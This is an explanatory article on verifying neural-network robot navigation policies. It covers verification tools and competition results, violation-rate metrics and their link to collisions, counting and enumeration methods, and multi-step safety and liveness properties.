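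*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed by Edoardo Manino, who turned 100 puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether any choice of true and false for up to 100 variables makes a long formula true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half produces a positive output unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the network's property is then a solution to the puzzle.

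The result concerns the hardest cases, so it is a poor guide to how hard a particular policy is to check. A trained network is not built to encode a puzzle, and many of its ReLUs stay in one linear part throughout a small box of inputs, which can make checking easier. But an engineer cannot know in advance how long a check will take, so tools run with a time limit and may return "unknown".

### Straight lines in place of intervals

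Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. For a neuron that is always in one linear part, it stores the exact formula. In the two-input network, it stores h₂ as r − a rather than as "between 0.1 and 1".

A ReLU that can be in either part has a kink, so no single linear formula describes it. The method encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

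α · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For h₁, z = a + r − 0.5 lies between −0.2 and 0.7, so the upper line is 0.7 · (z + 0.2) / 0.9. Replacing h₁ with this line gives a lower limit for the lead of "turn right":

h₂ − h₁ ≥ (r − a) − 0.7 · (a + r − 0.3) / 0.9

The right-hand side is smallest at a = 0.2 and r = 0.3, where it is about −0.06, so the bound narrowly fails to prove the property. Splitting the ReLU removes the error, because h₁ is exactly linear in each case. The lead is 0.5 − 2a in the first case and r − a in the second, and neither falls below 0.1 in the box.

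| Method | Guaranteed minimum lead of "turn right" |
|---|---|
| Intervals, whole box | −0.6 |
| Linear relaxation, whole box | −0.06 |
| Linear relaxation, one ReLU split | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.1 |

Two cases are enough here, compared with eight boxes for plain intervals.

The tool α,β-CROWN applies this idea on a large scale. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts step by step to make the final limit as tight as possible. The β refers to how it includes the condition from a split, such as z ≥ 0, when calculating the limits. Alternating between calculating limits and splitting is called branch and bound. ProVe works on the same principle but splits only inputs, while α,β-CROWN can also split neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool runs these calculations on a GPU, and for smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a constraint solver.

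Splitting makes a large difference on real networks. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples with a standard attack and then tried linear relaxation without splitting. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, finding 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Three tools that also split, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the 2021 comparison, Neurify needed more than five hours on average for the hardest property, although the two sets of properties are not identical and the hardware has changed.

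### How an engineer states the rule today

Corsi and colleagues objected that the older template required engineers to modify the network by hand to compare two outputs. Most tools now avoid this by accepting VNN-LIB, a common file format in which users join linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs with "and" and "or". Marzari and colleagues name action-ranking conditions as an example of what the format can express.

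A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the rule, so the engineer has to enter the rule's opposite. The earlier table of "never" and "always" rules gives the search conditions to use. Some tools do the subtraction themselves. Agate, one of the 2026 entrants, merges the network and the whole specification into a single larger network.

Rules that relate an output to an input, such as the 2024 shielding paper's rule that limits the speed output according to the front reading, used to need a workaround because output conditions in the older version of VNN-LIB could not refer to the inputs. One benchmark with a similar rule therefore adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a layer that computes the required combination. VNN-LIB 2.0, which appeared in 2026, can express more kinds of conditions, including properties that involve several networks.

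### Which tools work best, and how far to trust them

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues has the best recent comparison of verification tools for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. The differences grew with the number of properties on policies for other tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and bringing one aircraft into formation with another. Tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled particularly well. Marzari and colleagues still recommend constraint solvers for debugging a policy, because these return concrete counterexamples.

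These results may not apply to the rules in this field. The test problems concern whether small sensor errors around a given state can change the policy's action, so their boxes are small. Behavioural rules usually have much larger preconditions. In a larger box, more ReLUs can be in either part, the lines around them are farther apart, and the tool has to split more often. Also, none of the test policies drives a robot with a laser scanner.

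The 2026 competition covered a wider range of networks. In its main part, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems and Vibecheck settled 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that building a good verifier no longer requires years of work by a large team.

Verifiers have bugs themselves. In the competition, a tool loses 15 times as many points for an incorrect answer as it earns for a correct one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 of these, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Agate had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if every tool wrongly returns "holds", nobody may notice. They therefore include problems with hidden counterexamples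 that standard attacks rarely find. In the long term, they want to require a certificate for every proof.

Rounding causes further disagreements. The organisers run each counterexample through one fixed program and classify it separately if the outputs meet the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Two action scores that are closer together than this may swap order when the network runs on different hardware, so an engineer should run each counterexample on the robot's own computer. A "holds" verdict is more reliable if the proof requires the winning action to lead by a small margin. With a margin of 0.001, the same action still wins when rounding changes each score by up to 0.0001.

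### Policies that current tools can check

Verifiers work best on small, fully connected networks with few inputs. The TurtleBot3 and Panda policies are of this kind, as are the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The competition also includes twelve problems about safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all twelve. Each network in these problems combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the motion, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters in total.

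Whether a verifier can decide a property depends on the width of the input box as well as the number of parameters. A verifier may succeed with a huge network on a tiny box and fail with a much smaller one on a wide box. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its easiest problems change only a single pixel. Behavioural rules are hardest to verify for policies with many inputs, because these rules leave nearly all of the inputs free. Splitting the input ranges then produces too many boxes, so the verifier has to rely on tight relaxations and on splitting neurons.

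Recurrent policies keep a memory of earlier readings, so the same laser scan can lead to different actions after different histories. The precondition has to specify which memory states are possible, and this depends on the policy itself. If the verifier allows every value within an interval, it may return a counterexample with a memory that no real drive could produce. Alternatively, the verifier can link several copies of the network, one per time step. Ten steps of a policy with nine inputs make a problem with 90 inputs, and the proof covers only ten-step histories. Marzari and colleagues regard identifying the realistic memory states as an unsolved problem. They note that even with a perfect test for whether a memory state is realistic, describing all the unsafe ones exactly would be computationally intractable.

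**Camera-based policies** have thousands of inputs, and nobody can write "a chair is 20 centimetres ahead" as one interval per pixel. Chairs can be black or white and stand in bright or dim rooms. Intervals wide enough to include all these images also include almost every other image, including those of an empty floor. Verifiers can handle small changes to a given image. One benchmark for indoor robots uses networks that recognise objects in images of 32 by 56 pixels, and its problems allow the camera to move by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. This checks robustness for one view and does not establish how the network handles chairs in general.

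In another benchmark, the controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so an engineer can write a precondition such as "the aircraft is between 2 and 3 metres left of the centre line" instead of describing pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply if a real runway looks different because of snow or a parked truck.

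**Transformer policies** process a sequence of observations and weight each one by its relevance to the others. Computing these weights involves multiplications and exponential functions, so the network cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases. Linear relaxation can still enclose such functions between lines, and both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept transformers. The transformers in the 2026 competition are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and each problem allows every pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Marzari and colleagues describe verifying transformer policies as an open direction, partly because the length of the observation history can vary.

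An engineer who needs a proof for a robot with a camera can split the controller into a large network that estimates the distances to obstacles from the image and a small policy that chooses an action from those distances. A verifier can then check the small policy against the same rules as a policy that uses a laser scanner. If the large network misses a glass door, the small policy will receive a long distance and may drive the robot forward without breaking any of those rules.

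## What does a violation rate measure, and does it predict collisions?

The violation rate is the share of a property's precondition, by volume, on which a policy breaks the property. Corsi and colleagues introduced it in 2020 together with the safe rate, the share on which the verifier has shown that the policy respects the property. The two add up to 100% unless the verifier leaves some boxes undecided.

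For example, when the free distance ahead is between 0 and 0.3 metres and at least 0.5 metres are free on the right, the two-input network from the first section wrongly drives the robot forward if the distance ahead is above 0.25 metres. Violations therefore cover 0.05 metres of the 0.3-metre range, so the violation rate is 16.7% and the safe rate is 83.3%.

The violation rate depends on how the engineer defines the precondition. If "close ahead" means up to 0.5 metres, the same policy has a violation rate of 50%, and if it means up to 0.2 metres, the rate is zero. The scale of the inputs matters too. Over distances from 0.1 to 0.3 metres, the rate is 25%. If the policy instead receives one divided by the distance and chooses the same actions as before, the input runs from 3.33 to 10, the policy fails between 3.33 and 4, and the rate falls to 10%. Violation rates are therefore comparable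 only if they are based on the same precondition and input scales.

### Is the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure?

In 2020, Corsi and colleagues wrote that violation rates do not measure the true probability of a violation and usually give an upper or lower bound, because some states occur more often than others. This is correct but not very informative, since any number that differs from the true probability is above or below it. In 2021, they called the violation rate an upper bound for the actual probability of failure.

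The evidence for the 2021 claim is the CartPole comparison from the first section, in which the policy failed on inputs that rarely occur. This is a single comparison on one distribution of states, and it is easy to construct a case with the opposite result.

Suppose a rule forbids turning left when an obstacle is close on the left. The distance reading on the right can be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and the target can lie in any direction. The policy breaks the rule only if the right-hand reading is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres and the target lies within a certain 36-degree sector on the left. That is 20% of the range of right-hand readings and 10% of the target directions, so the violation rate is 2%.

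The robot is driving along a corridor with a wall half a metre to its right, and its target is in the room behind the left-hand wall. While it looks for the door, its readings keep falling in this small corner of the precondition. If that corner accounts for 30% of the robot's time in the precondition, the policy chooses the forbidden action in 30% of the decisions to which the rule applies. The 2% rate would then underestimate this frequency by a factor of 15, so it can't serve as an upper bound.

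In general, the two quantities are related as follows:

probability of a violation = violation rate × relative frequency

The relative frequency is how many times more often the robot receives a violating input than it would if all inputs in the precondition were equally likely. It is 15 in the corridor and was far below 1 in CartPole. The violation rate is an upper bound only when the relative frequency is at most 1, and nobody can calculate the relative frequency from the network alone. It depends on the building and, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey, on the policy, because the robot's actions determine where it goes next.

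In 2023, Marzari and colleagues also described the rate as the probability of violating a property, but their example draws all inputs with equal probability, whereas a robot receives some readings more often than others.

A violation rate determines the probability of a violation in a building only when the rate is 0% or 100%. If a verifier proves that the policy never breaks the rule on inputs that meet the precondition, the probability is zero in every building. If the policy breaks the rule on all such inputs, a violation is certain whenever the rule applies. For any rate in between, the probability can be anything from almost 0% to almost 100%.

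An engineer can measure the probability for one building without a verifier by letting the policy drive the robot around it. A program records the robot's readings, picks out those that meet the precondition and counts how often the policy chose a forbidden action. The violation rate is meant to cover readings that have not yet come up, which this count leaves out.

Calculating a collision rate from a violation probability also requires knowing how often the rule applies and how often a violation leads to a collision. Suppose the robot makes 18,000 decisions an hour and 1% of its readings meet the precondition, so the rule applies 180 times an hour. The policy then makes 3.6 forbidden choices an hour if the violation probability is 2%, and 54 if it is 30%. The number that end in a collision depends on whether later decisions correct them.

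### Estimating the rate from samples

The obvious way to estimate a violation rate is to draw random inputs from the precondition and find the fraction that break the rule. The precision depends on the number of samples, not on how many input variables the network has. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 12,000 samples give the rate to within 1.5 percentage points with at least 99% confidence. A small policy can process that many inputs in well under a second.

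A 2020 method by Corsi and colleagues cuts the precondition into boxes, as ProVe does, but estimates the range of each action score from a few random inputs in the box instead of computing guaranteed bounds. These estimates can be too narrow, as the first section showed, so the method can count an unsafe box as safe. On three properties of aircraft networks, its safe rates were within one percentage point of those from the formal verifier Neurify. Neurify took 240 to 363 seconds per property, and Corsi and colleagues report that their method was 400% to 726% faster.

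They also estimated the safe rate by running the policies in simulation and counting failures, and found this estimate very imprecise. But these runs visit some states in the precondition often and others never, so the count estimates how often violations occur in use rather than the safe rate.

Sampling cannot prove that a rate is zero. If a million random inputs produce no violation, the rate is below about 0.0005% with 99% confidence, but some inputs may still produce violations, and the robot may encounter those inputs much of the time.

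### Counting the violating inputs exactly

An exact count needs a verifier. Marzari and colleagues use one to check whether each box contains an input that breaks the property and whether it contains one that respects it. If no input breaks the property, the box is safe. If no input respects it, every input in the box is a violation. If the box contains both kinds, the program cuts it in half and checks each half the same way. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the violating boxes. In an example with two input variables in steps of 0.01, the program finds that 8,951 of 10,201 inputs are violations, or 87.7%.

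Finding one violation is NP-hard, as the previous section explained, and counting them all is at least as hard, because any count above zero shows that one exists. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P-complete"), which means it is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems of counting a puzzle's solutions. Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a network so that each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input. A program that counted violations quickly would therefore also count the puzzle's solutions quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

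Exact counting is slow even on small networks. Marzari and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Counting took 196 to 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours for those with five or ten.

They therefore designed CountingProVe, which counts only a small part of the precondition and scales up the result. It works like this:

1. Draw random violating inputs and cut the box along one input at their median, so that each part contains about half of the violations.
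2. Choose one of the parts at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
4. Multiply the violation rate in that part by 2 for every cut, and by the share of the volume that remained after each cut.

Suppose the true violation rate is 20%, and the first cut divides the volume into parts of 30% and 70%, each containing half of the violations. The violation rate is then 33.3% in the smaller part and 14.3% in the larger one. Multiplying either rate by 2 and by that part's share of the volume gives 20% (33.3% × 2 × 0.3 or 14.3% × 2 × 0.7).

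If the cut is badly balanced, with three-quarters of the violations in one part, the estimate is either 30% or 10%. The average is still 20%, so a poor cut makes the estimates vary more but does not bias them. To get a lower bound, CountingProVe reduces each estimate slightly, repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the smallest result, which has a less than 1% chance of exceeding the true rate. Running the same procedure on the inputs that respect the property gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and subtracting that bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

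| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Exact count, time | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Test network | 5 | – | over 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| Test network | 10 | – | over 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| Aircraft network 2.1 | 5 | – | over 24 h | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| Aircraft network 2.7 | 5 | – | over 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

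These times are hard to justify if the engineer only wants the rate. For the network with ten inputs, CountingProVe took five hours to produce an interval about three percentage points wide. The 12,000 random samples mentioned above would give the same width and confidence almost immediately. The method is also weak at low rates, which matter most for a robot that is nearly ready for use. For aircraft network 2.1, the upper end of the interval is eleven times the lower end. Corsi and colleagues (2024) say that CountingProVe performs poorly at rates of about 1% or less, and they confirm such results with a complete verifier.

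### Listing the safe and unsafe regions

A violation rate doesn't show where the policy fails. Enumeration methods return a list of regions, which engineers can use to see where to collect more training data or where a run-time check has to intervene. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduced an approximate enumeration method, ε-ProVe, because an exact list is at least as hard to compute as an exact count.

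A later method, RF-ProVe, comes from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). It uses a forest of decision trees to learn candidate regions from labelled inputs, then draws new inputs to check each region's purity, meaning the share of it that belongs on the list.

Suppose such a check requires a region to be at least 99% pure, and the program accepts the region only if all n new inputs from it belong. A region that falls short passes with a probability below 0.99ⁿ. With 1,000 candidate regions, the chance of accepting any bad region is below 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, so about 1,150 new inputs per region are enough to keep it below 1%. The result is not a proof, because the check allows each accepted region to contain up to 1% of the wrong kind of input.

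The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these two methods with an exact one and with PREMAP, which uses guaranteed bounds. Coverage is the share of the unsafe set that the returned regions contain, and the error is the share of the returned regions that does not belong there:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance (VCAS) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
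| | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Pole balancing (CartPole) | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
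| | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On the first task, giving up a tenth of the coverage cuts the time from almost two hours to under a second. On the other tasks, the probabilistic methods are 1.4 to 16 times as fast as PREMAP, and neither is always faster than the other.

Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on whether the engineer needs a list of unsafe regions or safe ones. If a program blocks the policy in the listed unsafe regions, 75% coverage means that it misses a quarter of the unsafe volume, while a 0.3% error means only that it blocks a few harmless inputs. With a list of safe regions, the missing quarter makes the robot more cautious than necessary, but the 0.3% consists of inputs wrongly listed as safe, on which the robot carries out a wrong action.

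### Violation rates and estimated aircraft collisions

The most direct evidence that violation rates predict collisions comes from aircraft collision avoidance. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues trained many policies for this task and selected six that all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They measured these rates on two rules, never to turn left when another aircraft is close on the left, and never to turn right when one is close on the right. A seventh policy met all 15 of the standard properties for the task:

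| Policy | Violation rate | Estimated collisions | Collisions ÷ violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 14.21% | 0.28 |
| 2 | about 40% | 9.34% | 0.23 |
| 3 | about 30% | 8.22% | 0.27 |
| 4 | about 20% | 5.04% | 0.25 |
| 5 | about 10% | 3.71% | 0.37 |
| 6 | about 5% | 0.72% | 0.14 |
| Meets all 15 properties | – | 0.56% | – |

Ranking the six policies by violation rate gives the same order as ranking them by collisions. If the two measures were unrelated, the rankings would match exactly in only 1 of 720 cases. Reward could not have separated the policies at all, which is a good reason to measure something else as well.

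The result is less useful for choosing between similar policies. Corsi and colleagues chose the six policies so that their violation rates were about ten percentage points apart, and differences that large are easier to detect than one between, say, 1% and 2%. The last column also varies by a factor of more than two, so the violation rate does not precisely predict the collision figure even within this task.

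Corsi and colleagues flew no aircraft in this experiment, even in simulation, and estimated collisions by comparing each policy's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations. The violation rate and the collision estimate therefore partly overlap, because a policy that turns towards a nearby aircraft breaks the rule and probably also chooses the wrong action according to the dataset. A real collision depends on a series of decisions, and a later one may correct the mistake. The comparison therefore shows only that the violation rate for two general rules predicts wrong decisions in dangerous situations.

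### Navigation policies with low violation rates

Their 2024 work tests the link on simulated robots that really can collide. Corsi and colleagues measured the violation rate, which they now call the adversarial rate, for nine navigation policies on the TurtleBot4. They trained five with PPO and four with another algorithm, TD3. They then ran each policy from ordinary starting positions and from positions close to the violating inputs that ProVe had found:

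| Policy | Violation rate (%) | Collisions, ordinary starts (%) | Collisions, starts near violating inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 23 |
| PPO 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 17 |
| PPO 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 21 |
| PPO 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 20 |
| PPO 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 19 |
| TD3 0 | 6.5 | 2 | 34 |
| TD3 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 12 |
| TD3 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 19 |
| TD3 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 26 |

In ordinary tests, the violation rate predicts collisions poorly. The policies with violation rates of 6.5% and 1.4% both collided in 2% of their runs. The collision rates have spreads of up to 1.5 percentage points, so a weak link could go undetected.

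Every policy collided far more often near its own violating inputs. The TD3 policies' collision rates followed the same order as their violation rates, but the PPO policies' did not. To test whether these starting positions are difficult for any robot, Corsi and colleagues started the other four PPO policies near the violating inputs of policy 0. These policies collided in only 1 to 3% of runs, so the danger comes from the particular policy rather than the position.

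The same method found faults that ordinary testing had missed. In Jumping World, the grid with four sensors, Corsi and colleagues tested 25 snapshots of policies from five training runs. Each snapshot completed 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, without a collision. The violation rates were 0.05 to 0.09%, but near the violating inputs the robots collided in 1.1 to 2.1% of runs.

A low rate is therefore no reason to skip further tests. The violating inputs are at least as valuable as the rate because the engineer can start those tests from them. The engineer has to look for them again after any further training because the violating regions can move. In Jumping World, they moved noticeably between snapshots only 20 episodes apart.

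Larger networks had higher violation rates in this study. Among navigation policies that had passed the same performance threshold, those with two hidden layers of 32 neurons averaged 1.69%, and those with six layers of 256 averaged 4.59%. Corsi and colleagues conclude that small networks may be preferable for safety-critical tasks. The type of activation function made no consistent difference.

In the CROP experiments, the policies with the second-lowest violation rates had by far the most collisions, which is another reason not to use the rate alone to predict collisions.

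### When safe rate and success rate part ways

During training, engineers usually use the success rate to decide which version of a policy to keep. In 2020, Corsi and colleagues tracked both the success rate and the safe rate over five training runs per task. Two rules required their TurtleBot3, which used 19 laser beams, to turn right when obstacles were close on the left and in front, and to turn left when they were close on the right and in front.

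The safe rate was high at first, when the robot had learned little and hardly moved. It then rose and fell roughly with the success rate as the robot learned. Around episode 25,000, the safe rate dropped while the success rate stayed high. Corsi and colleagues noticed that the robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The Panda arm showed a similar pattern, whereas in CartPole the safe rate continued to follow the reward. Corsi and colleagues found the same late drop in their 2021 experiments, where policies with equal success rates had clearly different safe rates.

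Rewarding speed can explain the drop. If the robot loses a little reward at each step, it gains by cutting corners as long as it doesn't hit anything in the training environment. Cutting corners doesn't lower the success rate, because the robot still arrives. It may cause collisions in a new building with narrower gaps, but these experiments do not test that. They show that the safe rate contains information the success rate lacks, and that the last version of a policy is not necessarily the best one to keep.

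### VIA: a safety rate over the states that a robot visits

A measure based on volume weights common sensor readings the same as ones that never occur. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking only states from the robot's own runs. Its framework, VIA, combines a training method with a check of the finished policy.

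During training, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step on which an obstacle is closer than 0.5 metres. Most methods limit the average total penalty per run, but VIA limits the average over the worst 10% of runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk. If nine runs have no penalty and the tenth has a total of 20, the average over all ten is 2, but the average over the worst 10% is 20.

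After training, the check examines each state along the recorded runs in four steps:

1. Allow every input of the network to be wrong by up to 0.01, to represent sensor error.
2. Use POLAR, a bound-propagation tool based on polynomials, to compute guaranteed limits on the forward speed and the turning speed that the policy can choose.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, which gives nine combinations.
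4. Simulate the robot's motion for one control interval with each combination, and compare the area it sweeps with a map of the obstacles.

A state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine simulations. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state, and He and colleagues kept the hidden layers at 26 neurons so that POLAR could handle the network.

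Only the limits on the forward and turning speeds are formally guaranteed. A combination of speeds between the nine tested could still cause a collision, and He and colleagues state that the check does not prove the robot is safe while it drives. The risk from untested combinations is probably small, because the limits for each speed were close together, about 0.02 metres per second apart for forward speed and 0.09 radians per second apart for turning.

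Another simplification is harder to judge. One of VIA's inputs is a cost budget that changes at every step during training, but the check holds it at its starting value. For later states, the check may therefore examine a different decision from the one the robot took.

He and colleagues compared VIA with six other training methods in a simulated arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight cylindrical obstacles. TD3 and TD7 have no safety constraint, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average cost, and WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit the cost of the worst runs:

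| Method | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Average cost | Safety rate, successful runs (%) | Safety rate, collision runs (%) | Overall safety rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7 | 15.0 | – | 98.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| TD7 | 78.0 | 12.0 | – | 97.3 | 84.7 | 95.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 | 97.4 | 86.4 | 94.3 |
| RCPO | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| WCSAC | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
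| CVaR-CPO | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| VIA | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

He et al. conclude from comparing RCPO and VIA that the safety rate captures risks that average cost misses. RCPO has the lowest average cost, so an engineer who looked only at cost would choose it, but VIA has a higher safety rate and fewer collisions. However, the differences in cost and collisions are both small compared with the spread between runs. For collisions, the difference is 2.3 points, and the spread is 4.9 for each method.

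The safety rate also ranks some policies above others that collide less often. TD3 had the second-highest overall safety rate, at 98.4%, but collided in 15% of its runs, while RCPO had a rate of 97.4% and collided in 4%. The same happened with two versions of VIA that He and colleagues trained with less focus on the worst runs. One had a safety rate of 98.7% and collided in 12% of its runs, and the other had a rate of 97.6% and collided in 10%.

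### How 8% collisions fit with a 99.2% safety rate

He and colleagues then tested the VIA policy in 500 trials on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory that matched the simulated arena. The robot reached its target in 90% of the trials and collided in 8%, up from 1.7% in simulation. The overall safety rate was almost the same as in simulation (99.2% compared with 99.1%), even though collisions had increased. He and colleagues take the similar safety rates as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world.

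Both figures can be correct because they count different things. The safety rate counts states, while the collision rate counts runs, and a run contains many states. The computing times that He and colleagues report imply about 91 states per run. In the physical trials, 99.9% of states in successful runs and 91.0% of states in collision runs passed the check. If every run had 91 states, and if the few runs that ended without success or collision were like the successful ones, 100 runs would look like this:

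| | Runs without a collision | Runs with a collision | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| States | 8,372 | 728 | 9,100 |
| States that fail the check | 8 | 66 | 74 |

The 74 failing states are 0.8% of the total, which gives the reported safety rate of 99.2%. Most of them occurred in the eight runs that ended in a collision, with about eight in each.

In an extreme case, a robot could drive safely for 90 steps and hit something on the 91st in every run. Its safety rate would be 98.9%, higher than that of six of the seven methods in the comparison, but its collision rate would be 100%. If a robot takes 91 steps per run and may collide at most once in 1,000 runs, no more than about one step in 91,000 can lead to a collision. A safety rate rounded to one decimal place cannot show whether a policy meets that standard. An engineer would learn more from the share of runs that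 contain at least one failing state.

The averages do not explain why 91% of the states in collision runs passed the check. Most of these states were probably harmless, because the robot was still far from the obstacle it later hit. Others may have passed because the check assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded. A delayed turn can cause a collision that the simulated motion avoids, and He et al. cite sensor noise and motor delays as reasons for the lower success rate on the physical robot.

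The check also covers only the next control interval. A robot can therefore pass while driving towards a wall too fast to avoid hitting it, as long as it does not come within 0.4 metres of the wall during that interval.

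## How can a property cover more than one decision?

A robot needs time to stop, so a decision that causes no contact in the next step can still make a collision unavoidable. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second, each of which can lower its speed by at most 0.05 metres per second. A step-wise property forbids any speed at which the robot would hit an obstacle before its next decision.

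With a wall 20 centimetres ahead, this property allows even full speed, which takes the robot only 5 centimetres further in one step. But it is already too late to stop. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, it covers 4.5 centimetres in the next step, then 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. These six decisions all obey the property, but they leave the robot half a centimetre from the wall, and the lowest speed available for the seventh step carries it 1.5 centimetres.

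Stopping from full speed takes 22.5 centimetres. An engineer can require the robot to brake as hard as it can whenever less than 27.5 centimetres is free, which is the stopping distance plus one step at full speed. If at least 27.5 centimetres is free, the robot still has room to stop after any step. If less is free, the robot is already braking, and each step uses no more distance than the stopping distance allows for it. This property of single decisions rules out a collision in a run of any length if the robot starts with enough room, the wall stands still and the front beam detects it.

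No threshold solves the problem of dead ends. Suppose a robot cannot reverse and needs a space 80 centimetres wide to turn round. It enters a corridor 60 centimetres wide and 3 metres long that is closed at the far end. Every forward step is safe until the last few, when the robot can only stop and wait for someone to fetch it. If its laser beams reach one metre, its readings at the entrance are the same as for an open-ended corridor of the same width, so a property that uses only those readings must allow both corridors or forbid both.

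### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. A recording of a single run can refute it. A liveness property requires that something good, such as reaching the target, eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, because the robot might still arrive later.

A counterexample to liveness is an endless run. If the policy is deterministic and nothing else moves, an engineer can describe some endless runs briefly, because a robot that returns to an earlier position and heading receives the same inputs and repeats the same decisions and movements forever.

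Amir and colleagues describe progress towards the target as the natural liveness property for navigation, but they found it difficult to formulate without a map. They instead check whether the robot can turn on the spot forever. A policy that passes this check can still fail to arrive, for example by endlessly circling a pillar.

### How turning on the spot makes loops checkable

Checking two decisions in a row requires knowing how the second set of readings depends on the first, which is usually impossible without a map. Suppose the beam 30 degrees to the left reads 0.5 metres and the robot drives 5 centimetres forward. If the beam first hit a wall parallel to the robot's path, it still reads 0.5 metres. If it hit a wall straight across the path, it now reads 0.44 metres. If it hit a thin post, it now misses the post and may read 1 metre.

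Turning on the spot avoids this difficulty. The TurtleBot3's turning angle equals the 30-degree gap between its beams, so after a turn most beams point where a neighbouring beam pointed before. If the readings from left to right are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. Amir and colleagues call this a sliding window. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30 degrees.

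They use it to look for three kinds of loop:

- **Alternating loop:** the robot turns right and then left, which brings it back to its original heading. The query links two copies of the network. Together the copies have 18 inputs, but only ten independent values, which are eight laser readings and the target's angle and distance.
- **Left cycle:** the robot turns left twelve times in a row and completes a full circle. The query links twelve copies, with 384 hidden neurons in total. In a static scene, twelve laser readings and the target's angle and distance determine all 108 inputs.
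- **Right cycle:** the same with right turns.

In all three queries, every reading is at least 0.2, so the robot always has room to drive forward. A loop is therefore a fault in the policy, not a sensible reaction to being boxed in. Amir and colleagues point out that matching the beams to the turning angle only makes the loops easier to find. Robots with other turning angles can get stuck in the same way.

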